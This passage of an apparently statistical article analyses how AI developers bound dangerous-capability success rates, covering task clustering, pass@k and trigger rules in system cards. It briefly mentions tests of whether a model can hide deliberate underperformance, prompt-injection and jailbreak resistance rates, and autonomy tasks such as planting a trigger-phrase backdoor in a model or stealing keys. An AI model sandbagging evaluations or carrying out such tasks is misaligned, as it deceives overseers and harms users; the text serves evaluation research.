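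For the invented data, N is 50 and c is 5. At a fixed-suite rate of exactly 20%, N·p̄ − 1 is 9, so the condition holds. The chance of five or fewer successes is therefore at most the binomial figure of 4.8%, however the success probabilities differ between tasks:

| Success probabilities on the ten tasks | Fixed-suite rate | Chance of five or fewer successes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on all ten | 20% | 4.8% |
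| 40% on five, 0% on five | 20% | 2.9% |
| 50% on four, 0% on six | 20% | 2.1% |
| 100% on two, 0% on eight | 20% | 0% |

At fixed-suite rates above 20%, the binomial chance is lower and the condition still holds. With 50 trials, the condition fails for the 95% bound only when the model succeeds 49 times, and a developer would not use that result to claim that the rate is low.

If the trials on each task are independent, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the model's average success rate on these ten tasks is below 20%. The same 50 trials do not support that claim for the wider population of tasks, because differences between tasks make the count of successes more variable when each repetition of the evaluation draws new tasks. Those differences make the count less variable when the tasks stay the same.

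### When every trial fails

If the model had instead failed all 50 trials, every observed rate would be zero, so the estimates of τ² and w would both be zero and the ICC would be 0/0. The data would contain no information about clustering, because a model that is equally bad at every task and a model that can do a few tasks the evaluator didn't draw could both produce this result.

We can still find the range in which the bound must lie. A task with success probability p produces five failures with probability (1 − p)^5. Averaged over the population, this is lowest when every task has the same success probability μ, which gives (1 − μ)^5. It is highest when the model always succeeds on a fraction μ of tasks and always fails on the rest, which gives 1 − μ. The chance that all ten tasks produce only failures is therefore between (1 − μ)^50 and (1 − μ)^10. Setting each of these to 5% gives

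1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8% and 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 25.9%

The lower figure is the pooled bound, which remains valid for the fixed-suite rate. Only the higher figure is guaranteed to be valid for the task-population rate, and it is the same bound that one trial per task would have given. The other 40 trials tighten the bound only for these ten tasks.

Whether the developer can show that the success rate is below the 20% trigger then depends on the ICC it assumes. The bound calculated from the effective sample size is below 20% if the ICC is less than about 0.68. An ICC of 0.59, as in the first invented data set, would give a bound of 18%. But a model that always succeeds on one fifth of the task population and never on the rest would have a 10.7% chance of failing all 50 trials.

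### Bounds that allow for clustering

Miller brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences to language-model evaluation in 2024, originally to handle groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage. For every pair of scores in the same group, the method multiplies their deviations from the mean and adds the product to the usual variance, so the standard error grows when scores within a group agree. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in many languages, it was 1.9 times as large.

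Repeated trials of one task also form such a group. Miller advises averaging the scores for each question and then computing the standard error across questions, and warns that pooling all the answers to compute it would give the wrong standard error.

An evaluator can also resample whole tasks. A program draws ten tasks at random, with replacement, from the ten in the suite, keeps all five trials of each drawn task, and computes the average success rate. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the 95th percentile of the averages as the upper bound.

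The clustered standard error, the t interval and the resampling method all estimate the spread between tasks from the tasks in the suite, which is unreliable with only ten tasks. If the model can do only a few tasks in the population, the suite may contain none of them, and then both the average and the estimated spread are too low. Bowyer and colleagues note that the t interval is exact only if the sample variance is independent of the sample mean, which is not true of success-or-failure data. For the model that always succeeds on one fifth of the population, all three methods give an upper bound of 0% whenever the suite contains none of those tasks, so they would falsely clear it at the 20% trigger 10.7% of the time.

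Survey statisticians have the same problem when they estimate a rare condition from interviews clustered in a few neighbourhoods. Edward Korn and Barry Graubard proposed an adjusted exact bound for such data in 1998. They divide p̂(1 − p̂) by the estimated variance of the average to get an effective sample size. For the invented data this is 14 rather than 15, because they use the pooled rate in the numerator. They then multiply it by the squared ratio of the t multiplier for 50 independent observations to the one for ten, which reduces it to 11.7 to allow for estimating the variance from only a few clusters. The exact bound for a 10% rate in 11.7 trials is 36%.

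Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, simulated texts nested within the people who wrote them and found that formula-based intervals were accurate only when they accounted for both the effective sample size and the correct degrees of freedom. Anglin also compared resampling whole people with a two-stage method that then resamples texts within each person. The two-stage method was more accurate when each person wrote a moderate number of texts, but it was too cautious when each wrote only a few, so it would probably be too cautious with five trials per task.

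Another option is a hierarchical Bayesian model, usually the beta-binomial, in which the tasks' success probabilities follow a beta distribution and the number of successes on each task is binomial. The evaluator sets priors for the average success rate and the amount of clustering, then updates both together from the data, so the bound reflects uncertainty about the ICC instead of relying on a single estimate.

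The table gives one-sided 95% upper bounds on the task-population rate for the invented data and for the all-failure case. The Bayesian row uses the priors from Bowyer and colleagues' clustered simulation.

| Method | Invented data (5 of 50) | All failures (0 of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered standard error | 23% | 0% |
| Resampling whole tasks | 24% | 0% |
| t interval on task rates | 25% | 0% |
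| Beta-binomial Bayesian model | 29–30% | 17% |
| Exact bound on effective sample | 32% | undefined |
| Korn and Graubard's adjusted bound | 36% | undefined |
| Exact bound on one trial per task | 26%, 39% or 51% | 26% |

In the last row, the evaluator keeps one trial per task, chosen before seeing the results. These trials are independent and each succeeds with probability μ, so the exact binomial bound has its guaranteed coverage, but the bound depends on which trials the evaluator keeps. For the invented data, the kept trials would include one success 68% of the time, giving a bound of 39%. They would include no successes 16% of the time, giving a bound of 26%, and two successes 16% of the time, giving a bound of 51%.

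No method gives an upper bound below the 20% trigger on the invented data, so the developer can't support the population claim by switching methods. The choice does matter when every trial fails. The first three methods then give a bound of 0%, as the Wald method does, and should never be used in that case. The Bayesian bound of 17% would put the model below the trigger, but it depends on the prior for the clustering, which the data can't correct. Without outside evidence about the ICC, 26% is the only defensible figure for a public claim.

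Korn and Graubard's bound seems the best default when several successes are spread over several tasks. It is easy to compute and needs no prior, but it has no strict guarantee because the effective sample size is only an estimate.

### Bowyer and colleagues' clustered simulation

Bowyer and colleagues tested several of these methods on simulated clustered data. For each data set, they drew the overall success rate θ uniformly between 0 and 1, and a number d from an exponential distribution with mean 1. They then drew each task's success probability from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution, which has mean θ. When d is small, the tasks' success probabilities tend to be near 0 or 1, and when d is large, they stay close to θ. The ICC in this model is 1/(1 + d), so its median across the simulated data sets is 0.59, the same as the estimate from the invented data.

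Intervals for θ were computed for each data set, with and without allowing for the clusters. When data was scarce, the Wald interval had the wrong coverage, even with clustered standard errors. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals also had the wrong coverage, because they treat all the trials as independent. Of the methods tested, only the Bayesian beta-binomial model had the right coverage across all the sample sizes.

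Clustered standard errors fail here for three reasons. With few tasks, the estimate of the spread between tasks is very noisy. The 1.96 multiplier is right only when that spread is known exactly. When successes are concentrated in a few tasks, the distribution of the average is too skewed to approximate with a normal distribution. Replacing 1.96 with the larger t multiplier helps only with the first two problems.

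The result is strong evidence against using clustered standard errors in small suites, but weaker evidence for the Bayesian model, because that model again assumes the distributions that generated the data. In the tests with a mismatched prior, the Bayesian intervals' coverage was generally at least as high as that of the Wald-type intervals, which is a weak standard for a safety claim.

They also write that they know of no readily available frequentist method for such clustered data. Korn and Graubard's bound is one, but it was not in the comparison. Testing its one-sided coverage with ten tasks and a true rate near 20% would be more useful for evaluators than another comparison with the Wald interval.

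### How strong the clustering is in practice

In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar in design to the invented one. They tested 16 configurations of models that fit on a single consumer graphics card on 15 data-engineering tasks, such as cleaning a public-transport timetable. They ran each task five times in each of three set-ups and computed 95% intervals by resampling whole tasks 10,000 times. These intervals were typically about 1.5 times as wide as intervals that treated the attempts as independent. This ratio corresponds to a design effect of about 2.25 and, with five trials per task, an ICC of about 0.3.

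The weakest model in the main comparison succeeded in 8 of 75 attempts, or 10.7%. Resampling tasks gave an interval from 0% to 24%. The Wilson interval, which treats the 75 attempts as independent, runs from 5.5% to 19.7%. If a 20% trigger had applied to this model, the whole Wilson interval would have been below it, but the task-based interval would have extended above it.

García-Carrasco and colleagues say their intervals apply to these 15 tasks, not to data engineering in general. This caution is justified, because all the tasks come from one project that the researchers took part in. But they computed the intervals by resampling tasks, which measures how much the average would change with a different draw of tasks. The intervals are therefore wider than they need to be for these 15 tasks alone.

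Milletarì and Kundu's benchmark results allow a more direct estimate of the ICC. They tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on five business scenarios, with about 100 tasks each, before and after fine-tuning. They don't give ICCs, but their average success rates, standard errors and task counts are enough to calculate them, given that they must have run at least 20 trials per task to estimate pass@20. Before fine-tuning, the ICC ranged from about 0.35 for banking support to about 0.7 for retail. After fine-tuning, it was higher in all five scenarios and reached about 0.8 in retail.

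With five trials per task, ICCs from 0.35 to 0.8 give design effects from 2.4 to 4.2, so 50 trials would provide as much information as 12 to 21 independent ones. The clustering in the invented data is therefore not unusual. The increase in ICC after fine-tuning suggests that a developer can't safely apply an earlier model's ICC to a new one. All these figures come from ordinary office tasks with success rates of about 45% to 70%, so they may not apply to dangerous-capability tasks on which models rarely succeed.

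### OpenAI's resampling of attempts

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety report published with those models in April 2025, describes a different kind of resampling. To get a 95% interval for the average success rate, OpenAI keeps the set of problems fixed and resamples the attempts on each problem. OpenAI used the same method in its GPT-5 system card later that year.

For the invented data, this method gives an interval from 6% to 14%. The eight tasks without a success add nothing to its width, even though the exact upper bound on each task's own success rate is 45%.

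The method keeps the problems fixed, so it can only measure uncertainty about the fixed-suite rate, and it underestimates that uncertainty. With n attempts per problem, the variance of the resampled attempts is on average (n − 1)/n of the true variance, which is 80% for five attempts and 50% for two. The exact pooled interval, from 3.3% to 21.8%, is wider than necessary for the fixed suite, but its coverage is guaranteed.

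OpenAI warns in both cards that the method can underestimate uncertainty for very small datasets because it leaves out the variation between problems. OpenAI adds that the intervals can be too tight when a problem's pass rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. A developer trying to show that a model is below a trigger will usually be in this situation.

The same o3 card reports tests on two simulated networks that OpenAI built for the models to attack, one modelled on a small online retailer and a simpler one with two machines. OpenAI ran 30 trials on the first and 16 on the second in each configuration, and no model completed either without being given part of the solution as code. For a single configuration without that code, zero successes gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate of 9.5% for the retailer network and 17% for the simpler one.

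Two tasks are very weak evidence about the wider range of networks that an attacker might face. Even if we treat the two networks as random draws from that range, the bound on the model's success rate across it could be anywhere from 6.3%, if all the networks are equally hard for the model, to 78%, if the model always succeeds on some and always fails on the rest. OpenAI analysed the two networks separately because they differ in difficulty, and did not report an average across them.

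## Average success and pass@k

The bounds so far are for a model that gets one try. Someone who wants to misuse a model can often run it again, and a model that writes a working exploit in one trial out of ten would succeed at least once in thirty trials about 96% of the time. Pass@k measures success with retries. For a task with success probability p, k independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

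pass@k for one task = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The suite's pass@k is the average of this quantity over its tasks. Pass@1 is just the average success rate under another name.

The measure comes from research on code generation. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing Python, on 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one trial each and 70.2% with 100. On three of the problems, its chances of success in one trial were 90%, 17% and 0.5%. In 100 trials, it would almost certainly solve the two easier ones at least once, and its chance of solving the hardest at least once would rise to 39%.

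### Estimating pass@k by counting subsets

Suppose the model succeeds in c of n trials on a task, and n is at least k. An evaluator could estimate pass@k by looking at only k of the trials and checking whether any succeeded. But the choice of k trials is arbitrary, so it is better to average over all possible choices. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k trials, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The share with at least one success is therefore

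estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If fewer than k trials failed, every group of k trials includes a success and the estimate is 100%. With 2 successes in 10 trials, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true pass@k. All the trials in any particular group of k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected share of all-failure groups is also (1 − p)^k. This holds even though the groups overlap and so are not independent, because the expected value of an average doesn't depend on independence. Chen and colleagues reach the same result by summing over the binomial distribution of c.

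Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, recommend counting subsets whenever the evaluator has at least k trials per task. They compared this method with a fitted statistical model on 104 pairs of an AI model and a benchmark, using 80 recorded trials per task as the reference. Counting subsets was more accurate in all six comparisons where k was no larger than the number of trials. The comparisons covered two metrics closely related to pass@k, one of which is the average of pass@1 through pass@k. Estimating pass@k for k above the number of trials requires further assumptions.

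### Why substituting the observed rate is biased

Putting the observed rate p̂ = c/n into the formula instead of counting gives the estimate 1 − (1 − p̂)^k. By Jensen's inequality, this estimate is too low on average, even though p̂ is right on average. The curve 1 − (1 − x)^k flattens as x rises, so a p̂ above p raises the estimate less than a p̂ the same distance below p lowers it.

For k = 2, the estimate 1 − (1 − p̂)² is too low by exactly p(1 − p)/n on average, because the expected value of (1 − p̂)² is (1 − p)² plus the variance of p̂. The error can be large when k is close to n. With five trials of a task whose true success probability is 20%, the true pass@5 is 67%, but the estimate 1 − (1 − p̂)⁵ averages 52%.

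Chen and colleagues attribute the error to drawing k trials with replacement from the n recorded ones, which can count the same failure twice. They found that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k. A model can therefore seem to improve because the evaluator ran more trials. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the bias also makes the model look safer than it is.

Putting the suite's overall average into the formula causes a different error, because it ignores the differences between tasks. For the invented data, with its success counts of 1 and 4 on two tasks and 0 on the other eight, the estimates of pass@5 are:

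| Method | Estimated pass@5 |
|---|---|
| Substitute each task's observed rate, then average | 17% |
| Count subsets on each task, then average | 20% |
| Substitute the overall average of 10% | 41% |

### What the average reveals about pass@k

A 10% average success rate is compatible with very different values of pass@k. If the model has a 10% chance on every task, pass@10 is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, pass@10 is still 10%.

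These two cases are the extremes. On any single task, k trials are at least as likely to produce a success as one trial, so pass@k can't be below the average. The upper limit follows from Jensen's inequality again, this time applied to the differences between tasks rather than to chance in the trials:

average ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − average)^k

Pass@k equals the upper limit when every task is equally hard, and equals the average success rate when each task is either always or never solved. If all 164 of Chen and colleagues' problems had been equally hard for Codex, an average of 28.8% would have implied a pass@100 of almost 100%. The actual pass@100 was 70.2%, so many of the problems were far harder than the average suggests.

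Two systems can also differ widely on one measure and hardly at all on the other. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for choosing which words to fill in first, using a language model that can write text in any order. On a set of mathematics problems, one rule had an average success rate of 39.3% and another had 52.8%, but their pass@k values were 83.8% and 85.1%. Of two rules compared on a harder mathematics competition, the one with the higher average had a slightly lower pass@k.

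Milletarì and Kundu found something similar with their Qwen model. Fine-tuning raised the average success rate in all five scenarios, including by 14.5 percentage points in banking support. But the 95% interval for the overall difference in pass@5 included zero, and pass@20 was almost the same for the two models. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. If the tasks had been dangerous, the average would have suggested that the original model was considerably safer, even though a user with twenty tries at each task would have solved almost as many with either model.

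### Pass@5 in the invented data

The developer in the invented example has shown with 95% confidence that the average success rate on the ten tasks is below 19.9%. If so, pass@5 on those tasks is at most 1 − 0.801^5, or 67%. This bound is valid but very loose, because it allows for all ten tasks being equally hard.

We can also bound pass@5 directly. With five trials per task, the estimate for a task is 100% if any trial succeeded and 0% otherwise. The model succeeded at least once on two of the ten tasks, so the overall estimate is 20%. If the tasks are a random sample from the population, the ten outcomes are independent, and each is a success with probability equal to the population's pass@5. The exact binomial bound therefore applies, and for 2 successes in 10 the upper bound is 51%.

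The same 51% bound is valid for pass@5 on the fixed suite because, by Hoeffding's theorem, differences between the tasks can only reduce the probability of a count of two or fewer here.

The direct bound is tighter here because the successes are concentrated in two tasks. If the five successes had come from five different tasks, the bound on the average would still have been 19.9% and the resulting bound on the suite's pass@5 still 67%, but the direct bound would have been 78%. As with one-sided and two-sided bounds, an evaluator has to choose between the two methods before seeing the data.

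If every trial had failed, the two methods would have agreed. The 5.8% bound on the fixed-suite rate implies a pass@5 of at most 25.9%, which is also the exact bound for no successes in ten tasks. The four extra trials on each task don't lower the guaranteed bound of 25.9% on the task-population rate, but they extend it to pass@5, which is at least as large as the average success rate.

But 25.9% is the lowest upper bound that ten tasks can give, so a developer cannot use the direct method on this suite to show with 95% confidence that pass@5 is below 20%.

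### Why the estimate is coarse when k equals n

With five trials, one success and five successes give the same estimate of pass@5. With ten trials, the estimate is 50% for one success, 78% for two, 92% for three and 98% for four. Chen and colleagues warn that estimates of pass@k from only k trials can have high variance, and they ran 200 trials per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance for a single task. Writing q for 1 − p, it is

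variance = Σ w_r · (q^(2k−r) − q^(2k)), summed over r = 1, 2, …, k

where w_r = C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)

Here w_r is the probability that two groups of k trials, each drawn at random from the n recorded trials, share exactly r trials. Groups that share no trials are independent and add nothing to the variance. When k equals n there is only one group, so the variance is q^k · (1 − q^k), the same as for a single trial that succeeds with probability pass@k.

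For a task with a 20% success probability and a true pass@5 of 67%, the standard error falls as follows:

| Trials on the task | Standard error of estimated pass@5 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 47 percentage points |
| 10 | 29 percentage points |
| 20 | 19 percentage points |

Averaging over all 252 possible groups of five trials gives a slightly more precise estimate than splitting the ten trials into two separate groups, which would give a standard error of 33 points. As with average success, extra trials do not reduce the uncertainty due to the choice of tasks.

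Five trials give very little information about a single task's pass@5, because together they are only one observation of what a user with five tries would experience. After five failures, the upper bound on the task's success probability is 45%, and a task with that probability has a pass@5 of 95%.

Milletarì and Kundu point out that putting the observed rate into the variance formula gives a standard error of zero when every trial on a task fails. The Wald interval has the same fault. For the invented data, the estimated standard error of the suite's pass@5 would be 4.7 points, and a normal approximation would put the upper bound at 28% rather than 51%.

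The estimate with k = n is coarse, but it has an advantage for safety claims. Each task gives one yes-or-no outcome, so an evaluator can use the exact binomial bound without estimating how strongly trials cluster within tasks. With ten trials per task, the evaluator could still use the exact bound for pass@5 by deciding in advance to count only the first five.

### Which measure fits a trigger

Pass@k suits a trigger when the user can retry easily and recognise success. Someone developing an exploit can usually do both, because they can run the model against a private copy of the software, where nobody notices the failures, and see whether the exploit worked.

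Average success is the appropriate measure when the user has only one try because failure does serious damage or exposes them. An intruder on a live network may set off an alarm with the first failed attempt, and the defenders can then close the hole. In a laboratory, a wrong answer about a protocol can waste weeks of work. The user also may not be able to tell which of five answers is right, especially if they are asking because they lack the training.

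Retries lose most of their value when the user can't recognise success. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the success rate of a user who has an oracle to pick the best of k samples. They tested this with a version of Codex that they had trained further on correct solutions:

| How the user gets an answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One sample | 37.7% |
| 100 samples, keeping the one the model rated most probable | 44.5% |
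| 100 samples, keeping any that passed the tests | 77.5% |

Without the tests, 99 extra samples improved the result by only 7 percentage points. For a user who can only partly check answers, the relevant rate is therefore between the average and pass@k.

Some products do part of the retrying themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a "pro" setting that uses parallel computation when answering. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations in this setting because it judged the ordinary thinking model's results to be strong proxies. They may be, but a low average success rate on the ordinary model doesn't establish this, because the success rate with several attempts could still be much higher.

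The value of k should be the number of attempts a user could make, not the number of trials the evaluator ran. The evaluator also needs to configure the model for that k. Chen and colleagues found that a small version of Codex did best at a sampling temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied attempts are more useful when only one has to succeed. Reporting pass@100 at a temperature tuned for average success will therefore understate what a persistent user could achieve.

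A trigger has to specify the measure as well as the percentage. "Below 20%" is a stronger claim about pass@5 than about the average, because pass@5 can't be lower than the average. In the invented data, the developer can claim that the average on the ten tasks is below 20%, but the bound on pass@5 is 51%. If the developer could choose the measure after the test, it would always do better by choosing the average.

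Pass^k, despite its similar name, is the probability that all k trials succeed, so it measures reliability rather than the benefit of retrying.

### What current system cards report

Developers use both measures, sometimes for what appears to be the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The model gets five attempts at each vulnerability. It receives full credit if any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program. Otherwise, its score is the share of 16 intermediate goals that at least one attempt reached. The benchmark score is therefore pass@5 with partial credit, estimated from exactly five trials per vulnerability.

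GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI gives no interval for this score in the text and warns that the model's exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated it. A perfect score requires only one full exploit per vulnerability, so from 41 to 205 of the 205 attempts could have succeeded.

For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also used 41 V8 vulnerabilities but reported averages over runs. The model's 222 full exploits in 410 runs could have come from as few as 23 of the vulnerabilities or from all 41. The published figures therefore don't show which model does better with one attempt or with five.

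Anthropic has also used the average for other hacking tests. *Cybench*, a page of outside notes on Anthropic's results, covers 35 challenges from hacking competitions, scored as pass@1. With 30 trials per challenge, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89%, 96% and 100% respectively. Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% with ten. According to *Section 3* of the same notes, Anthropic also used pass@1 for CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known vulnerabilities, and Mythos Preview scored 83%. The notes give no intervals for either test.

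Outside evaluators sometimes combine the two approaches. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates for short challenges, including 100% for simulated network attacks and 52% for evasion. It also reports that Astra solved a longer scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved. The average is more useful for evasion, because an attacker who is detected may not get another try.

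For biology, OpenAI compares the share of questions the model answers correctly with a threshold, usually based on human experts' scores. This share is a sensible measure for tests of whether the model can help novices troubleshoot laboratory work, since a novice may not recognise a correct answer. Astra was below the threshold on one of the four tests for novices, a set of 108 open-ended questions about laboratory protocols. It scored 41.36%, or 45.37% if refusals count as successes, against a threshold of 54%.

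The text does not give an interval or the number of attempts OpenAI ran per question. The score of 41.36% does not correspond to a whole number of questions out of 108, so it probably averages several attempts, unless the grading allows partial credit. As a rough check, 45.37% corresponds to 49 of 108 questions, for which the exact one-sided 95% upper bound is just under 54%. The result therefore barely supports a claim that the average is below the threshold.

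OpenAI does give intervals elsewhere in the card. It tested whether Astra can hide deliberate underperformance by running three samples on each of 400 questions and 50 coding tasks, and plotted 95% Wilson intervals. If OpenAI pooled the three samples as independent trials, those intervals are too narrow as estimates of how Astra would perform on the wider range of tasks.

The card also uses both approaches for attacks on the model itself. When an attacker tries to talk the model into giving harmful help, OpenAI counts the defence as successful only if it holds in all n attempts, so the failure rate is the attacker's pass@n. For malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other content, OpenAI reports the average per query, and Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries could succeed as rarely as 0.2% of the time, if a few attacks always work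 and the rest never do, or as often as 19% of the time, if every attack has the same small chance of working.

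## Rules that count a task as solved after one success

Some developers run each task several times, count it as solved if any trial succeeds, and compare the number of solved tasks with a trigger. The share of tasks solved this way estimates pass@k, where k is the number of trials. Whether the trigger is met therefore depends on how many trials the evaluator runs, even if the trigger is worded as a single-trial success rate.

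### Anthropic's one-in-ten rule

In early 2024, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude 3 Opus needed the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the next tier of its Responsible Scaling Policy. One concern was whether the model could gather resources, exploit software and keep itself running without human help. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, the model would reach the warning line if it passed at least half of five tasks "with at least a 10% pass rate", which Anthropic explained as succeeding at one in ten attempts.

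Each of the five tasks was meant to take an expert two to eight hours. In one, the model had to add a backdoor to Flask, a tool for building websites. In another, it had to fine-tune an open-source language model to misbehave whenever a secret phrase appeared in its input. The other three were stealing user keys from a service like Anthropic's, setting up a copycat of that service, and writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines.

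Anthropic concluded that Claude 3 Opus was clearly below the threshold because it had failed at least three of the five tasks. The model did pass a simplified version of the copycat task that left out registering a misspelled domain name. Anthropic sometimes began with easier versions, reasoning that a model that failed the easy version would also fail the full one. It also sometimes ran fewer than ten trials, for instance when the model repeatedly made no meaningful progress.

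Anthropic no longer uses this rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the original policy in October 2024, and Anthropic acknowledged then that it had already switched to different autonomy tests. By March 2025, its thresholds for AI research concerned whether a model could fully automate entry-level research work or dramatically speed up the scaling of AI. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports. The Claude Opus 5 system card from the same month refers to a threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration", which is not a count of solved tasks.

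One problem with task counts is that models become too capable for the tasks. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a page of outside notes, Claude Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every task in Anthropic's automated research suite. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its AI research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. The 2024 rule was at least precise enough for outsiders to calculate how often it would give the wrong result.

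### One task as a test of a 10% success rate

"A 10% pass rate" can refer to the model's true success probability on a task, while "one in ten attempts" describes an observed result. An evaluator who sees ten failures and concludes that the true probability is below 10% is carrying out a statistical test, and the test is weak:

| True success probability | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
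|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 26% | 95% |

A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt fails all ten attempts 35% of the time. With a 5% chance, it succeeds at least once 40% of the time. The task is equally likely to count as solved or unsolved when the chance per attempt is 6.7%.

Neither ten failures nor one success in ten attempts is strong evidence of whether the true probability of success is above or below 10%. Ten failures give a 95% upper bound of 26%, and one success in ten gives a 95% lower bound of 0.5%. To show with the same confidence that the probability is below 10%, the evaluator would need 29 failures in a row.

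Stopping early makes the test even weaker. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 59% chance of failing all of the first five. Using an easier version of the task helps, because an upper bound on the success rate for the easier version also applies to the full task.

### How often the whole rule misses

Half of five is two and a half, so the model reaches the line by passing three tasks. If it has the same success probability p on every task and the evaluator runs n attempts at each, the chance that a task counts is

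q = 1 − (1 − p)^n

and the chance that at least three of the five tasks count is

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

If a model has a 10% chance of success on each trial (p = 10%) and gets 10 trials per task (n = 10), it has a 65% chance of solving a given task at least once (q) and a 77% chance of reaching the line. The rule therefore misses this model 23% of the time, even though the model meets the 10% standard on every task.

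The rule does worse when the model's abilities are uneven. Suppose the model has a 10% success probability on three tasks and can't do the other two at all. It still meets the standard on more than half the tasks, but it reaches the line only if it succeeds at least once on each of the three, so the rule misses it 72% of the time. If its success probability on those three tasks were 30%, the rule would still miss it 8% of the time.

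If a developer treats a result below the line as proof that the model lacks a 10% success probability on at least three tasks, that conclusion can be wrong in 72% of repetitions, compared with a 5% false clearance rate for a valid 95% bound.

Anthropic may still have been right about Claude 3 Opus, and its staff also examined how the model failed. On the fine-tuning task, for example, the model trained a smaller model but couldn't debug the training of the full-size one across several graphics processors. Evidence that a model gets stuck at the same step is more persuasive than a count of zero successes, although it was not part of the rule.

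### Changing the number of attempts

Keeping the requirement of one success but running more attempts makes the rule much more sensitive. The following table gives the chance of reaching Anthropic's line when the model has the same success probability on all five tasks:

| Success probability on each task | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 11% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 4.6% | 42% |
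| 5% | 8% | 32% | 93% |
| 10% | 33% | 77% | 99.9% |
| 15% | 60% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 80% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Running more attempts lowers the trigger in practice. The success probability at which the model has an even chance of reaching the line falls from 12.9% with five attempts to 6.7% with ten and 2.3% with thirty. A developer who runs thirty attempts to be thorough could find that a model with a 5% success probability on each task almost always reaches a line described as 10%.

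More attempts also reduce the misses when the model can do only some of the tasks. The next table gives the chance of missing a model that has a 10% success probability on some of the five tasks and no chance on the rest:

| Tasks with a 10% success probability | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 72% | 12% |
| 4 | 81% | 43% | 1% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% | 0.1% |

To bring the worst case down to 5%, the evaluator would need 39 attempts per task. But a task that the model has only a 2% chance of solving on each attempt would then count as solved 55% of the time. The extra attempts would reduce the misses but also set off the trigger for much weaker models.

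Alternatively, the evaluator could keep the proportion fixed and require three successes in thirty attempts. A model with a 5% success probability on every task would then reach the line 5% of the time, down from 32% under the original rule. But a model with a success probability of exactly 10% on every task would fall short 34% of the time, up from 23%. Although extra attempts make the observed rate more precise, a model exactly at the standard can still easily miss it by chance.

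Anthropic's rule for hacking ability in the same model card required a model to succeed at least once in five attempts in at least two of six classes of expert-level tests. Anthropic's security researchers also had to judge that the successful transcripts showed expert intuition. If each class had a single test, a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt on all six would meet the numerical part of the rule 41% of the time. The rule would miss, 55% of the time, a model with a 20% chance per attempt on two of the tests and no chance on the others.

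The second condition could override the count. Claude 3 Opus scored 30% on one vulnerability-discovery task, but the experts were not concerned, partly because it had needed substantial hints. (Five attempts scored as pass or fail can't produce 30%, so Anthropic presumably ran more on that task.)

### Google DeepMind's solved-in-N rule

Google DeepMind uses a similar rule for hacking tests, with far more attempts. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) counts a challenge as solved if at least one of N attempts captures the "flag", a hidden piece of text that proves the attack worked. The first version of the suite has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard.

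N has varied widely between models, from 10 to 30 for the Gemini 2.0 models to 200 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column below shows how many of the 12 hard challenges an imaginary model would solve on average if it had a 1% success probability on each:

| Attempts per challenge | Gemini model | Success probability for an even chance of solving | Average hard challenges solved by the imaginary model |
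|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 models (lowest) | 6.7% | 1.1 |
| 75 | 3 Pro | 0.9% | 6.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 Pro | 0.7% | 7.6 |
| 200 | 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 10.4 |

The imaginary model doesn't change between the rows, but its score rises from about one challenge to about ten.

Google DeepMind says it increased N for newer models to get a better signal on difficult tasks with a low success probability. It says the results are not strictly comparable across models, and that it cares more about measuring the newest models accurately than about keeping the test constant. This is a reasonable priority, but a trigger set as a number of solved challenges then has to be adjusted whenever N changes. The report's text doesn't give the number of solved challenges that triggers an alert.

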